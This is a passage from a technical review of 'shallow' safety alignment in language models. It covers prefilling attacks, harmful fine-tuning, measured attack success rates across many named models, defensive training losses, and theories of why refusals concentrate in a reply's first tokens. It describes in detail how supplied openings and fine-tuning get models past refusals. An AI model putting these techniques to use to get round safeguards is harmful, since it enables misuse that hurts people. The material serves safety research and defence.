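Every weight is 1 at the start of fine-tuning, when the two models are identical. As fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it was in the original model, its weight falls, and it falls faster when β_t is large. If a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is still 0.89 with a β_t of 0.1, but about 0.02 with a β_t of 2, so training on that token has practically stopped.

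Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary loss. Gemma's rate was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%.

With the same loss but a β_t of 0.1 at every position, the ASR was 86.2%, so the stronger limits on the first five tokens account for nearly all of the protection. A β_t of 2 at every position also protected the model, with an ASR of 0.5%, but made it hard to train for other tasks. After fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, it solved only 2.1% of the problems, compared with 37.4% when the limits were strong only at the start and 41.7% with the ordinary loss.

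The method also needed a warm-up, in which Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Every weight begins at 1, so the earliest steps have no protection, and ordinary fine-tuning removed most of Llama-2's refusals within six steps. Without the warm-up, the ASR was 29.1% instead of 4.6%. The warm-up did not protect the model on its own, since ordinary fine-tuning with it still led to an ASR of 89.4%.

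These results are good evidence that Llama-2's resistance to this attack depended mostly on the first five tokens. Later results are less clear-cut. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same loss to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 500 harmful examples among 4,500 ordinary ones. This lowered the ASR on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from about 95% to 80.0% when the ordinary examples were mathematics problems, and to 45.5% with each of two text-classification datasets. Both figures are far above the 4.6% for Llama-2. Wang, Shi and colleagues were comparing the loss with a method of their own, and they used different training settings and a guard model as the judge, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the gap.

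Tian and colleagues tried to protect only the first token by penalising the model, during harmful fine-tuning, for departing from its original first-token probabilities on eight harmful prompts. The average attack success rate across the five models was still 71.9%. When they also trained the model on every token of a two-sentence refusal to those prompts, the rate fell to 23.1%. When they kept the penalty but trained on only the refusal's first token, the rate was 61.7%, so the later tokens evidently mattered.

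The result may differ from Qi and colleagues' because one token is too few, since a reply that begins with "I" can become either a refusal or a harmful answer. Eight prompts may also have been too few to keep the first token unchanged for other requests. In either case, training on a full refusal teaches a model to continue a refusal it has begun. It doesn't train the model to stop after harmful text, which deep alignment would require.

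### A small set of tokens

The words of a refusal may matter as much as their position. Wang, Shi and colleagues looked for tokens that are more probable in an aligned model than in its base model when responding to harmful requests. They generated safe responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared its probabilities with the base model's at every position, and averaged each token's difference over all positions and requests. The ten tokens with the largest differences include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma.

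Raising the top 50 tokens' scores enough to multiply their odds by about 150 at every step of Qwen2.5-7B's reply cut the ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%. With 50 random tokens instead, the ASR was 35.0%. So a small part of the vocabulary can be enough to steer a model into refusing, much as a supplied opening can. Some of the drop may come from garbled replies, though, which a judge looking for harmful content would pass as safe.

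Forbidding the 50 tokens had a much smaller effect, raising the ASR to 41.5%. Wang, Shi and colleagues take the rise as a sign that safety relies on these tokens. But most replies were still not harmful, which suggests that the model had other ways to avoid complying.

Their protection method limits how much fine-tuning changes these tokens at every position in the reply, using the original aligned model as a reference. With news-classification data and 10% harmful examples, it held the HarmBench ASR to 13.5%. When the reference model reads a harmful training answer, the harmful text can lower its confidence in refusal tokens, which makes it a poor guide. The method corrects for this by mixing in predictions the reference model makes without seeing the user's request. In a step-by-step comparison, this correction alone cut the ASR from 51.5% to 10.5%, more than any other part of the method.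 The final version, which reduces the correction at later positions, had the 13.5% ASR.

### Recognising harm without refusing

All the KL measurements on harmful answers compare two models' next-token predictions on supplied text. They show where the predictions differ, but not whether either model internally represents the text as harmful. A model might represent a request as dangerous and still predict the same next token as a model that doesn't.

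Tian and colleagues found that three of their models still held information about whether a request was harmful after harmful fine-tuning. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt. In the later layers, the probes' AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was above 0.97 both before and after the fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned models complied with at least 97% of harmful requests in one test. Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each version, so the results don't show that the model used the information in the same way as before.

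While those probes examine the prompt, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) looks for a similar signal inside the reply. It inserts the assistant header partway through and examines the model's internal activity at the header's tokens. The further a harmful reply had gone, the more clearly this activity separated it from harmless text. The signal was strong at the inserted header and much weaker at the reply's own tokens. A model may therefore have usable information about harm deep into a reply, even where its next-token predictions barely differ from the base model's.

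## Supplying the opening of the reply as a test of depth

Researchers can test what an aligned model would write after harmful text, which the KL measurements don't show, by prefilling the first k tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Repeating this for several values of k shows how the rate of harmful replies, or of refusals, changes with the length of the supplied opening.

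### Reading the curve

The test needs N harmful requests and a harmful answer to each, usually from another model. Write xᵢ for a request and hᵢ for its harmful answer. The attack success rate at depth k is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid x_i,\ \text{first } k \text{ tokens of } h_i)$$

At k = 0 this is the ordinary test, in which the model writes its own opening.

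An invented example shows the shapes the curve can take. Three models each refuse 98% of the time at the first token but differ in how likely they are to break off once harmful text has begun. The shallow model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off at each later token, and the deep model has a 2% chance. The third has a 2% chance up to token 100 and 0.1% after that. A continuation counts as harmful if the model writes 200 more tokens without breaking off.

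| ASR of each model | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Deep for 100 tokens | 0.2% | 13% | 31% | 82% | 82% |
| Deep | under 0.1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

All three models look safe when no opening is supplied. The curve for shallow training jumps within a few tokens and then stays flat, while the curve for deep training hardly rises. Long openings are worth testing because at five tokens the third model still looks much more like the deep model than the shallow one.

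Some researchers count refusals instead, which inverts the curve. They then have to decide how many tokens to wait for a refusal. The deep model breaks off within 200 tokens 98% of the time, but within 50 tokens only 64% of the time, so a short wait would make it look much worse than it is.

### From five tokens to thousands

Qi and colleagues plotted such a curve in 2024, using the same harmful answers as in their KL measurements. The ASR of the aligned Llama-2-7B rose from zero with no tokens supplied to 42.1% with 5, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

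About three-quarters of the rise came in the first five tokens. The last step, from 20 tokens to 40, added 0.9 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. This is the pattern one would expect from shallow training. The rise also came over roughly the same tokens where the KL divergence was high.

The curve levelled off at 57%, though. Later safety training might account for the remaining 43%, but it need not, because even the base model's rate was only 68.6% with no opening supplied, and the strict scoring counted vague or incomplete answers as safe. A curve for the base model with the same 40 tokens supplied would have shown how much of that 43% safety training could explain.

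Forty tokens is only a sentence or two. *Any-Depth Alignment* extended the test to thousands of tokens, which required long harmful answers that well-trained models seldom write. To get them, the researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model until it complied with every request in four standard sets. The model's answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers cut them off at various depths, gave the openings to other models, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases.

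On AdvBench, one of the four sets, several models, including OpenAI's then-new gpt-oss, refused about 100% of the requests when none of the reply was supplied and fewer than 10% when the first 25 tokens were. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the AdvBench requests and between 0% and 1.3% of those in the other sets. Claude Sonnet 4, which *Any-Depth Alignment* presents as an example of strong, deep alignment, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These results are for models without an added defence. Models with the defences tested did better in the same test.

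A continuation can be neither a refusal nor a useful harmful answer, so subtracting these refusal rates from 100 doesn't give a figure comparable to Llama-2's ASR. Llama-2 gave no clearly harmful continuation about 44% of the time after 20 tokens, while the models in the later test refused less than 10% of the time after 25. The models and requests were different, but some of the gap probably comes from replies that rambled without refusing or helping much.

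The 50-token window could also miss some late recoveries, as it does for the deep model in the invented example, but it seems unlikely to miss many in Gemma's case. A model that eventually broke off most harmful answers would usually break off some of them within 50 tokens. With even a 1% chance of refusing at each token, about 39% of continuations would contain a refusal within the window, and Gemma's figure was close to zero.

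### Fifty open-weight models

Both tests covered fairly few models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 models from six providers. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Their main test set has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

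Each request had 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, for a total of 115 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if two guard models both rated the reply as sufficiently harmful. The guard models received the request and the continuation but not the supplied opening, because they might have counted harmful text in the opening against the tested model, which hadn't written it.

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The request-level rate is the percentage of requests for which at least one of the 115 attempts succeeded. The strategy-level rate is the percentage for which at least one of the five versions of a single kind of opening succeeded, and they report it for the best of the 23 kinds.

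The baseline gave each model the same number of chances without any supplied opening. The researchers sent every request 115 times and divided the replies into 23 groups of five, so that both measures had a baseline figure for comparison. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests through repetition alone, so a high request-level rate for that model is only weak evidence of prefilling's effect.

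Most of the six large, recent models examined most closely did better on the baseline but failed when given an opening to continue. The strategy-level rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for four others, but only about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The request-level rate was close to 100% for nearly all the models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the results also depend on whether the opening is placed in the reasoning or in the answer.

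Neither measure gives the chance that a single attempt will succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^m$$

If all requests are equally hard, a q of only 1.5% is enough to produce DeepSeek-R1's 83% over 115 attempts. If some are harder than others, the average q must be higher. Over just five attempts, a model that complies 20% of the time on every request would have a success rate of 67%. But if it always complied with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, the rate would stay at 20%.

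These figures therefore aren't directly comparable to Llama-2's 57%, which is an average over single attempts. The request-level rate is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent attacker could get, since someone who runs a model at home can try as often as they like. To learn how far into a reply safety training has an effect, we need the rate for one attempt.

The same problem affects the finding on model size. Struppek and colleagues compared models of different sizes within five families and found that larger ones were generally no safer, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they did worse. The comparison used the request-level rate, which was near its maximum for many models. A model that complied on 4% of attempts would score 99% on this measure, and one that complied on 40% would score 100%. The result is therefore good evidence that size alone won't stop a persistent attacker, but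 it doesn't rule out that larger models resist a single attempt much better than smaller ones.

The study also doesn't give a depth curve, because Struppek and colleagues varied the wording of the openings and left a systematic test of length to future work. Their results show that the weakness was widespread in open-weight models in early 2026, but how deep the protection went in each model remains unknown.

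### What else a longer opening changes

A longer opening moves the model to a later position, puts more harmful text in front of it, and commits the reply more firmly to answering. Shallow alignment, as Qi and colleagues define it, is mainly about position. A curve that falls with k therefore doesn't measure depth directly, because it can't separate the effect of position from the other two effects.

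The text of an opening matters as well as its length. In the FAR.AI study, the most successful kind of opening worked 73.7% of the time on average across the six large models, while one of the least successful worked 19.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also found a large gap between the two nearly identical openings they tried on Olmo's base model. If small changes in wording can matter this much, comparing two models' curves is fair only when both models continue the same text.

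Two controls could help separate the causes. The first would open the reply with forty harmless tokens about the general subject, so that the model starts writing at position 41 with no harmful text in the reply and little commitment to a harmful answer. The second would put the harmful passage in the user's message and ask the model to continue it, which supplies the content but leaves the model free to choose its first token. If a model refused reliably in both cases but continued the same passage when it appeared in its own reply, commitment would be the main problem, and it would be misleading to say that its safety training was only a few tokens deep.

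Some evidence suggests that position alone isn't the obstacle. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that inserting the assistant header partway through a harmful reply brings refusals back in most well-aligned models, even hundreds of tokens in. The harmful text is still there and the position is almost the same, but the model is now at what looks like the start of a new reply. Perhaps safety training mainly taught these models to refuse at the start of a turn, which in ordinary use is also the start of the text they write.

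Another difficulty is that a long opening may supply part of the answer. If a harmful answer has five steps and the opening contains three, the model only has to produce the last two. A model that couldn't have written the whole answer might manage that, so its ASR could rise with k for reasons unrelated to safety. The opening may also contain most of what a person wanted, in which case the continuation adds little harm even if a judge marks it as a success. To supply a very long opening, an attacker would first need another model's harmful answer, so a 500-token opening is more useful for studying a model than for showing how people misuse one.

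One way to allow for ability is to compare each model with a version that doesn't refuse. Struppek and colleagues did something close to this with three models whose weights other developers had edited to remove refusals. They tried each request five times on these versions, without supplying an opening. The edited Qwen3-Next Thinking had a success rate of 78.2%, only slightly above the 75% that the original reached with 115 attempts and supplied openings. So safety training may not explain all of the original's failures on the remaining quarter of requests. Some may have been answers that the judges found too unhelpful to count, although the edited version may also have kept some of its refusals.

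The quality of the answers followed a slightly different pattern. GPT-5.2 compared pairs of successful replies and rated the edited version's reply better than the prefilled one in 92.2% of cases for Qwen3-Next Thinking and 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct. For GPT-OSS-120B, it rated the prefilled reply better in 86.9% of cases. In the Qwen models, safety training may still have made later text vaguer without causing a refusal. The awkward supplied openings could also have made it vaguer, and neither effect would show up in a success rate.

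The tested model would also rarely write the supplied text itself. The harmful answers for both curves came from GPT models, and Llama-2 or Gemma may respond to them differently than to their own harmful text. They might stop more often because the style is unfamiliar or the switch to compliance is abrupt. They might also continue more often, if their training included examples of stopping after their own mistakes but not after another model's. A fairer test would take harmful replies that the model itself wrote under a jailbreak, cut them off at different depths and replay them after the request without the jailbreak.

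Unfamiliar text can also lower the ASR by confusing the model. Struppek and colleagues supplied similar openings for harmless mathematics problems. Most kinds barely affected Qwen3-Next's accuracy, but a few reduced it, and those generally had low ASRs too. A low ASR after an opening that reduces accuracy would be weak evidence of deep safety training. Testing each kind of opening on harmless questions helps to catch this, since a model that can't continue a harmless answer properly probably hasn't recognised danger in the harmful one.

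These difficulties affect some conclusions more than others. If a model continues almost every harmful answer when given the first 25 tokens, its training evidently doesn't make it stop there, whatever the reason. A continuation rate that stays low as the supplied opening gets longer is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model would stop at any point in its own replies, but it could also mean that the supplied text confused the model, or that the model was trained on examples very much like the test.

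### Who can still supply an opening

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies, because they control the software that feeds tokens to the model. When people use a model through a company's API (the interface through which other programs send requests to the model), the company decides whether they can prefill. Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers' APIs supported prefilling, but did not name the providers.

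Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prefill Claude's response*, used to recommend supplying the opening of Claude's reply to skip preambles, enforce an output format and keep Claude in character during role-play. Prefilling was not available with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before answering. Qi and colleagues had already pointed out in 2024 that the same feature could help people get around refusals.

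Anthropic withdrew prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6. The February 5 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) records that the model does not support it, and the model's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason, calling the feature "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". The notes for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days later, don't mention prefilling.

Newer Claude models have followed Opus in restricting prefilling. In October 2026, Anthropic warned developers that code written to prefill Claude Haiku 4.5's replies can produce an error on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that prefilling returns an error on both models, as it did on Fable 5.1, and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

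This makes the curve harder for outside researchers to measure. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 for retirement from its API in June 2026, so they can no longer count on repeating the 100-token result there, and they can't run the same test on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic can still run it. In its automated audit of Opus 4.6, the auditor model could supply incomplete replies, but Anthropic told the scoring model that harmful behaviour after such an opening was not an opportunity for real-world misuse and shouldn't count towards many of the scores. That is sensible for estimating what customers could do with the model, but it also means that a model with shallow protection could score well on those measures.

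Callers can still invent earlier turns of a conversation in which the model appears to have cooperated. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to this, though less so than other models, and describes supplying an incomplete reply as the more powerful technique. This difference fits the evidence on depth. After an invented earlier turn, the model still generates the first token of its new reply, which is where safety training seems to have the most effect. When a caller supplies the opening of the reply, that token is already fixed.

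## Why training leaves later tokens almost unchanged

Training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, even though none of the usual methods treats them specially. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the training data lack examples of recovering from a harmful start, refusals in the data always come at the start of the reply, later tokens get a weaker training signal, and a model tends to continue whatever it has begun. These explanations overlap, and more than one may be true.

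### Missing recoveries

Qi and colleagues briefly offered the simplest explanation alongside their KL measurements. The written examples for SFT rarely show a reply that starts to give a harmful answer and then stops. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for this, because once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, the reward model has almost nothing to penalise later in the reply.

The policy gradient, which is the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the weights to raise the average reward, makes this precise:

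$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\, r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Here r(y) is the reward for the reply, and the average runs over replies that the model itself writes. Replies that begin with a particular harmful opening c contribute

$$\pi_\theta(c \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big|\, y \text{ begins with } c \Big]$$

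The probability of the opening therefore multiplies everything that training could teach the model about what to do after it.

Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001. Then about 100 of every 100,000 sampled replies begin with it. If the model breaks off 1% of those replies, the sample contains about one recovery that the reward could reinforce. If the opening's probability falls to 0.00001, 100,000 samples contain about one harmful opening, and the chance that they include a recovery is about 1%. Training that makes harmful openings rarer therefore removes the examples from which the model could have learned to stop later.

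This part of the argument depends on most training requests being plain ones. If developers include jailbreaks that often get past the first token, harmful openings become common again, and reinforcement learning should teach some recovery. It is hard to tell from published work how many developers do this or how it affects depth.

Preference pairs are a more serious difficulty, because the rejected reply can be a complete harmful answer, so the harmful text isn't missing from training. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested whether including this text is enough to protect a model against attacks. They trained the base version of Llama 3 70B on 3,000 harmful instructions, each with a safe reply and a harmful one. With standard safety tuning, the attack success rate averaged 70.6% over six kinds of attack. DPO on the pairs lowered it only to 60.9%, whereas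 training the model to switch from the harmful text to a refusal lowered it to 8.8%.

The methods aren't entirely comparable, because the last one trained the model to predict "sorry" at every position in the harmful reply, which gave it far more practice at refusing late. But the comparison does suggest a narrower explanation, that the data lack examples of switching from harmful text to refusal, which adding harmful text alone doesn't supply.

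The DPO loss shows how a model can learn from a complete harmful reply without changing its later predictions. In the gradient, each pair has the weight

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

where g is, as before, the rise in a reply's log probability since the start of training. Suppose β is 0.5, and training raises the probability of the refusal's opening from 0.02 to 0.98 and lowers that of the harmful opening from 0.9 to 0.002. These two changes alone make the difference in brackets about 10, and the σ term falls from 0.5 to 0.007. Training on this pair has then nearly stopped, even if every prediction after the opening is the same as before.

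### One score for the whole reply

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment is what one should expect from any objective that scores finished replies. The paper is purely mathematical and has no experiments. It writes h_t for the expected harm of the finished reply given its first t tokens, and shows that the gradient of expected harm is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

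The covariance is taken over the possible tokens at position t. If some lead to more expected harm than others, training shifts probability toward the safer ones. If all lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position adds nothing to the gradient. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which nothing in the reply can change its harmfulness. Suppose every reply that starts with "I cannot" stays safe and every reply that starts with "Sure" turns out harmful. The horizon is then at the opening, and the objective produces no gradient for the tokens after it.

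The formula's outer average weights each opening by how often the model writes it, so rare harmful openings count for little. A second reason is that the covariance can be zero even when harmful openings are common. If half of all replies opened harmfully but none ever recovered, training would have no safer continuation to reinforce. Young concludes that longer training or more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the shallow model is already the best solution to the training problem as posed.

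The gradient at later tokens is exactly zero only if the opening fully determines whether the reply is harmful, and in practice it doesn't. Llama-2 gave a clearly harmful continuation only 57% of the time after 40 harmful tokens, so later tokens still affected the outcome, at least as the judge scored it. For such cases, Young proves a weaker result, that the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its "harm information", the variance in harm that the token there resolves. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001 and leads to harm 90% of the time, and other openings never lead to harm. The opening then accounts for about 90% of the variance, which leaves about 10% for all later tokens together.

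The probabilities of later tokens can change a good deal during training without shifting in a safer direction. According to *S2T-RLHF* (2026), when a reply has a single reward at the end and the model's running estimate of that reward is poor, most of the reply's tokens get an advantage of the same sign. The advantage determines whether an update makes a token more or less probable, so one update makes nearly all of a rewarded refusal's tokens more probable, including the last. This seems to contradict Young's formula, but the formula describes the average over many replies, in which changes unrelated to harm cancel out.

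The reward may also depend mostly on a reply's opening. Qi, Qiu and colleagues, a different group from the one that introduced shallow alignment, cut the replies in preference datasets short at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what was left. Their paper, *Shallow Preference Signals*, reports that what distinguishes preferred replies often lies in their early tokens. If a reward model learns to score a reply mainly by its opening, a reply that turns from harm to refusal might score little higher for the turn. Young raises a similar concern, that a reward model may have a harm horizon of its own.

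Other formal work describes shallow models without explaining how they arise. According to Young's summary, Kao and colleagues (2025) treat writing a reply as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present state. Some harmful states are absorbing, meaning the process never leaves them, and Kao and colleagues prove that replies converge on these states geometrically. They also find that combining several models can make up for the shallowness of each. These results don't show whether better training would have produced a deeper model, which Young set out to determine.

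### Refusals always in the same place

Yuan and colleagues blame what they call refusal position bias. In safety data, words such as "sorry" and "I cannot" consistently appear in the first few tokens of the reply. They argue that the model therefore has to decide from the request alone whether to refuse, without seeing how the reply develops. They add that it may come to rely on position itself, so that it refuses at the start or not at all.

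In the version published in 2025, Yuan and colleagues ran 800 queries from six kinds of attack on two aligned Llama 3 models and counted where refusals appeared. The 8B model refused within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. For the 70B model, the counts were 441 and two. About 0.6% of the 8B model's other 322 replies therefore contained a later refusal. Some of the 322 were probably harmless anyway, so this isn't quite the rate at which the model recovers from a harmful start, but it suggests that these models rarely stop once they have started answering.

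These counts, though, cover the models' replies, not their training data. A model would refuse early and seldom late under any of the four explanations, so the counts confirm the pattern but don't show that position bias caused it.

Changing the training data gives better evidence. In the 2024 version, Yuan and colleagues report that after standard safety tuning, "sorry" came at the very beginning of more than 80% of Llama 3 70B's safe replies. When they put a stretch of harmful text of random length before each refusal in the training data, that share fell to 50.7%, and in another 42.9% of safe replies the word came between the 6th and 30th tokens. This suggests that the position of refusals in the data affects where the model refuses. But the new examples both moved the refusal later and showed the model harmful text followed by a refusal, and either change could explain the result.

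When researchers insert the assistant header partway through a reply, the model starts refusing again. This also fits position bias, provided that the relevant position is just after the header rather than within the first five tokens of the reply.

### Weaker signals at later positions

Bach and colleagues argue that the training loss itself favours early tokens. They measure the strength of the signal at position t by the size of the gradient there:

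$$\text{GradMag}(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\rVert_2$$

They give two reasons why it should shrink as t grows. Early tokens have shorter chains of dependency, so their signal is less diluted when it reaches the weights. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

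Neither reason is very convincing. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, pass every position through the same number of layers, and each position has direct access to all earlier ones. The gradient from a late token's loss therefore doesn't have to pass through more layers than an early token's to reach the weights. All positions also share the same weights, so early positions have no separate weights that could receive more training. The computation at an early position does receive gradient from later losses, but GradMag(t) omits this effect because it includes only the loss at position t.

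How surprising a token is matters more directly. A model gives each token a score, z, before converting the scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_t)}{\partial z_{y_t}} = 1 - \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

For cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the target token's logit is one minus the probability the model gives that token. It is 0.96 for a token with a probability of 4% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%, wherever the token appears in the reply. The large early gradients that Qi and colleagues measured during harmful fine-tuning fell on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, so the measurements can't show whether the gradients were large because the tokens came early or because they were improbable.

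Bach and colleagues' evidence for their explanation is indirect. They counted "base-favoured" tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. They attribute the early ones to a conflict between the two models' preferences, and the later ones to a lack of training signal. They therefore use the same measure as evidence of strong training early in the reply and weak training later. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the aligned version of Llama 3 8B, so some of the difference may come from the change of model generation.

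In one of their experiments, while the aligned Llama 3.1 8B was writing, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates any difference between the two models. With four tokens of the reply supplied, the ASR fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. If safety training had left the predictions after those four tokens unchanged, there would have been no useful difference to exaggerate. Training therefore seems to have moved them in a safer direction, but not far enough to alter the outcome. However, the exaggeration was extreme, with a KL divergence from the base model of 6 to 10 instead of 0.5 to 1.8, and four tokens is still early in the reply.

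### Carrying on with what has begun

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* starts from the behaviour of the base model. Autoregressive consistency is the tendency of next-token prediction to extend whatever the reply has begun, be it a refusal or a harmful answer. Formally, a base model has it on a set of replies if, for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

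In other words, after enough of the reply, the next token is nearly certain.

Suppose developers now train this model on a refusal. The opening is improbable, so it produces a large gradient. Once the opening is in place, the base model already expects the rest, and tokens that the model expects have little to teach it. The paper proves that, when training starts, a late token's contribution to the gradient is less than

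$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. It then shows by induction that small training steps preserve this situation. A step that hardly changes the late predictions leaves them nearly certain, so the next step hardly changes them either. The result covers both SFT and DPO.

The proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of each later token, which isn't true of real replies. The paper measures the probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assign to the next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rises sharply after the first few positions but levels off at around 0.5. The paper acknowledges this and argues that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do. That is a fair description of the text, but the theorem's limit is 0.14C when ε is 0.01 and 2C when ε is 0.5,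 and a limit of 2C rules out almost nothing. Also, in a refusal of 300 tokens, hundreds of moderately surprising late tokens could together affect training more than a few very surprising early ones, unless their gradients happen to cancel.

For SFT, this may also be the wrong thing to explain. The late tokens in the training data belong to refusals, so larger gradients there would mainly teach the model to word its refusals differently. Ordinary SFT on refusals never directly trains the model's predictions after harmful text, however large the gradients are. The lack of examples in which a reply recovers from harmful text seems enough to explain why those predictions change little. Consistency explains more for DPO, where the training data includes the harmful reply. If the base model already predicts the middle of that reply well, the gradient that should make it less probable is small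 at the tokens where the model would have to recover.

If the model extends whatever it is currently writing, a refusal at the start of a reply should also give little protection once harmful text follows it. The paper tests this on Llama-2-7B-Chat after a further round of training on ordinary refusals. It cuts a refusal off at a random point, adds a short harmful passage and lets the model continue. With 25 harmful tokens, the ASR was 76.6% when they came partway through a refusal and 75.3% when they came at the very start of the reply. At 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%. The preceding refusal made practically no difference, and the extra refusal training does not appear to have made the model robust.

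The scoring probably inflates these rates. An attempt counted as a success if the next 50 tokens contained none of the listed refusal phrases. After an interrupted refusal, a model could easily resume explaining why the request is dangerous without repeating a listed phrase, and that reply would still count as harmful.

Consistency could also have explained the opposite result. The reply began as a refusal, so a model that returned to refusing would have been consistent with the earlier, longer part of the text. The definition doesn't specify which part the model should follow when the two conflict. The experiment shows that it usually follows the most recent text.

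### Telling the explanations apart

One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would train three copies of the same base model on the same harmful requests and refusals. The refusal would come at the start of the reply in the first copy's data, after 50 tokens of harmless preamble in the second's, and after 50 tokens of a harmful answer in the third's. Only the refusal's tokens would count towards the loss. The researchers would then start each copy's replies with harmful openings of various lengths and see which copies refuse. A separate run with preference pairs would compare harmful replies that are likely under the base model with ones that are unlikely.

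| Possible result | Missing recoveries | Position bias | Weaker late signals | Autoregressive consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals after a harmless preamble teach the model to stop after harmful text | Hardly | Yes | No clear prediction | Hardly |
| The first token of a refusal at position 51 has a small gradient when training starts | No prediction | No prediction | Yes | No, because the token is surprising |
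| Hard-to-predict harmful replies in preference pairs change late predictions more than easy ones | No | No | No | Yes |

The copy trained on the harmless preamble matters most, because its training examples move the refusal later in the reply without showing the model any recovery from harmful content. The experiments described so far do not include this condition.

The third copy resembles the training data Yuan and colleagues made by putting harmful text before refusals. Their model learned to refuse later in a reply from only 3,000 harmful instructions and two passes through the data. A late refusal therefore seems easy enough to learn when the data contain one, which counts against the idea that late positions inherently receive too weak a signal. The result fits missing recoveries and position bias equally well. It is also compatible with consistency, since the model gives low probability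 to a refusal that interrupts a harmful answer, and training on one should produce a large gradient.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* trained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings. After this training, attacks using 25 harmful tokens succeeded 3.8% of the time at the start of a reply and 18.4% of the time in the middle of a refusal. Both rates are far below the roughly 75% seen without the training, so much of what the model learned carried over to the middle of a refusal. The gap between them suggests that the model also learned something specific to the situation in its training examples, which is easiest to explain if the training data matter most.

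Young proposes a different test for models that already exist. Because all positions share the same weights, training on the opening can accidentally change predictions far into the reply. Young predicts that these changes are unrelated to safety. Late in a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions should differ from the base model's, but the aligned model should be no more likely to start a refusal. The test would give both models the same harmful text and measure the KL divergence between them and each model's probability of a refusal token at every position.

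The proof gives this prediction only limited support. It shows that late changes are unrelated to harm in replies whose opening has already settled whether they are harmful, which is true almost by definition. It has little bearing on harmful text that someone else supplies and that the model would hardly ever write. Refusal training might still affect how the model continues such text, through the shared weights. The result from exaggerating the differences in Llama 3.1 hints that it does, at least at a depth of four tokens. Measuring this directly would require long replies and many samples to detect small changes in the chance that the model breaks off.

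## Replies that refuse and then comply

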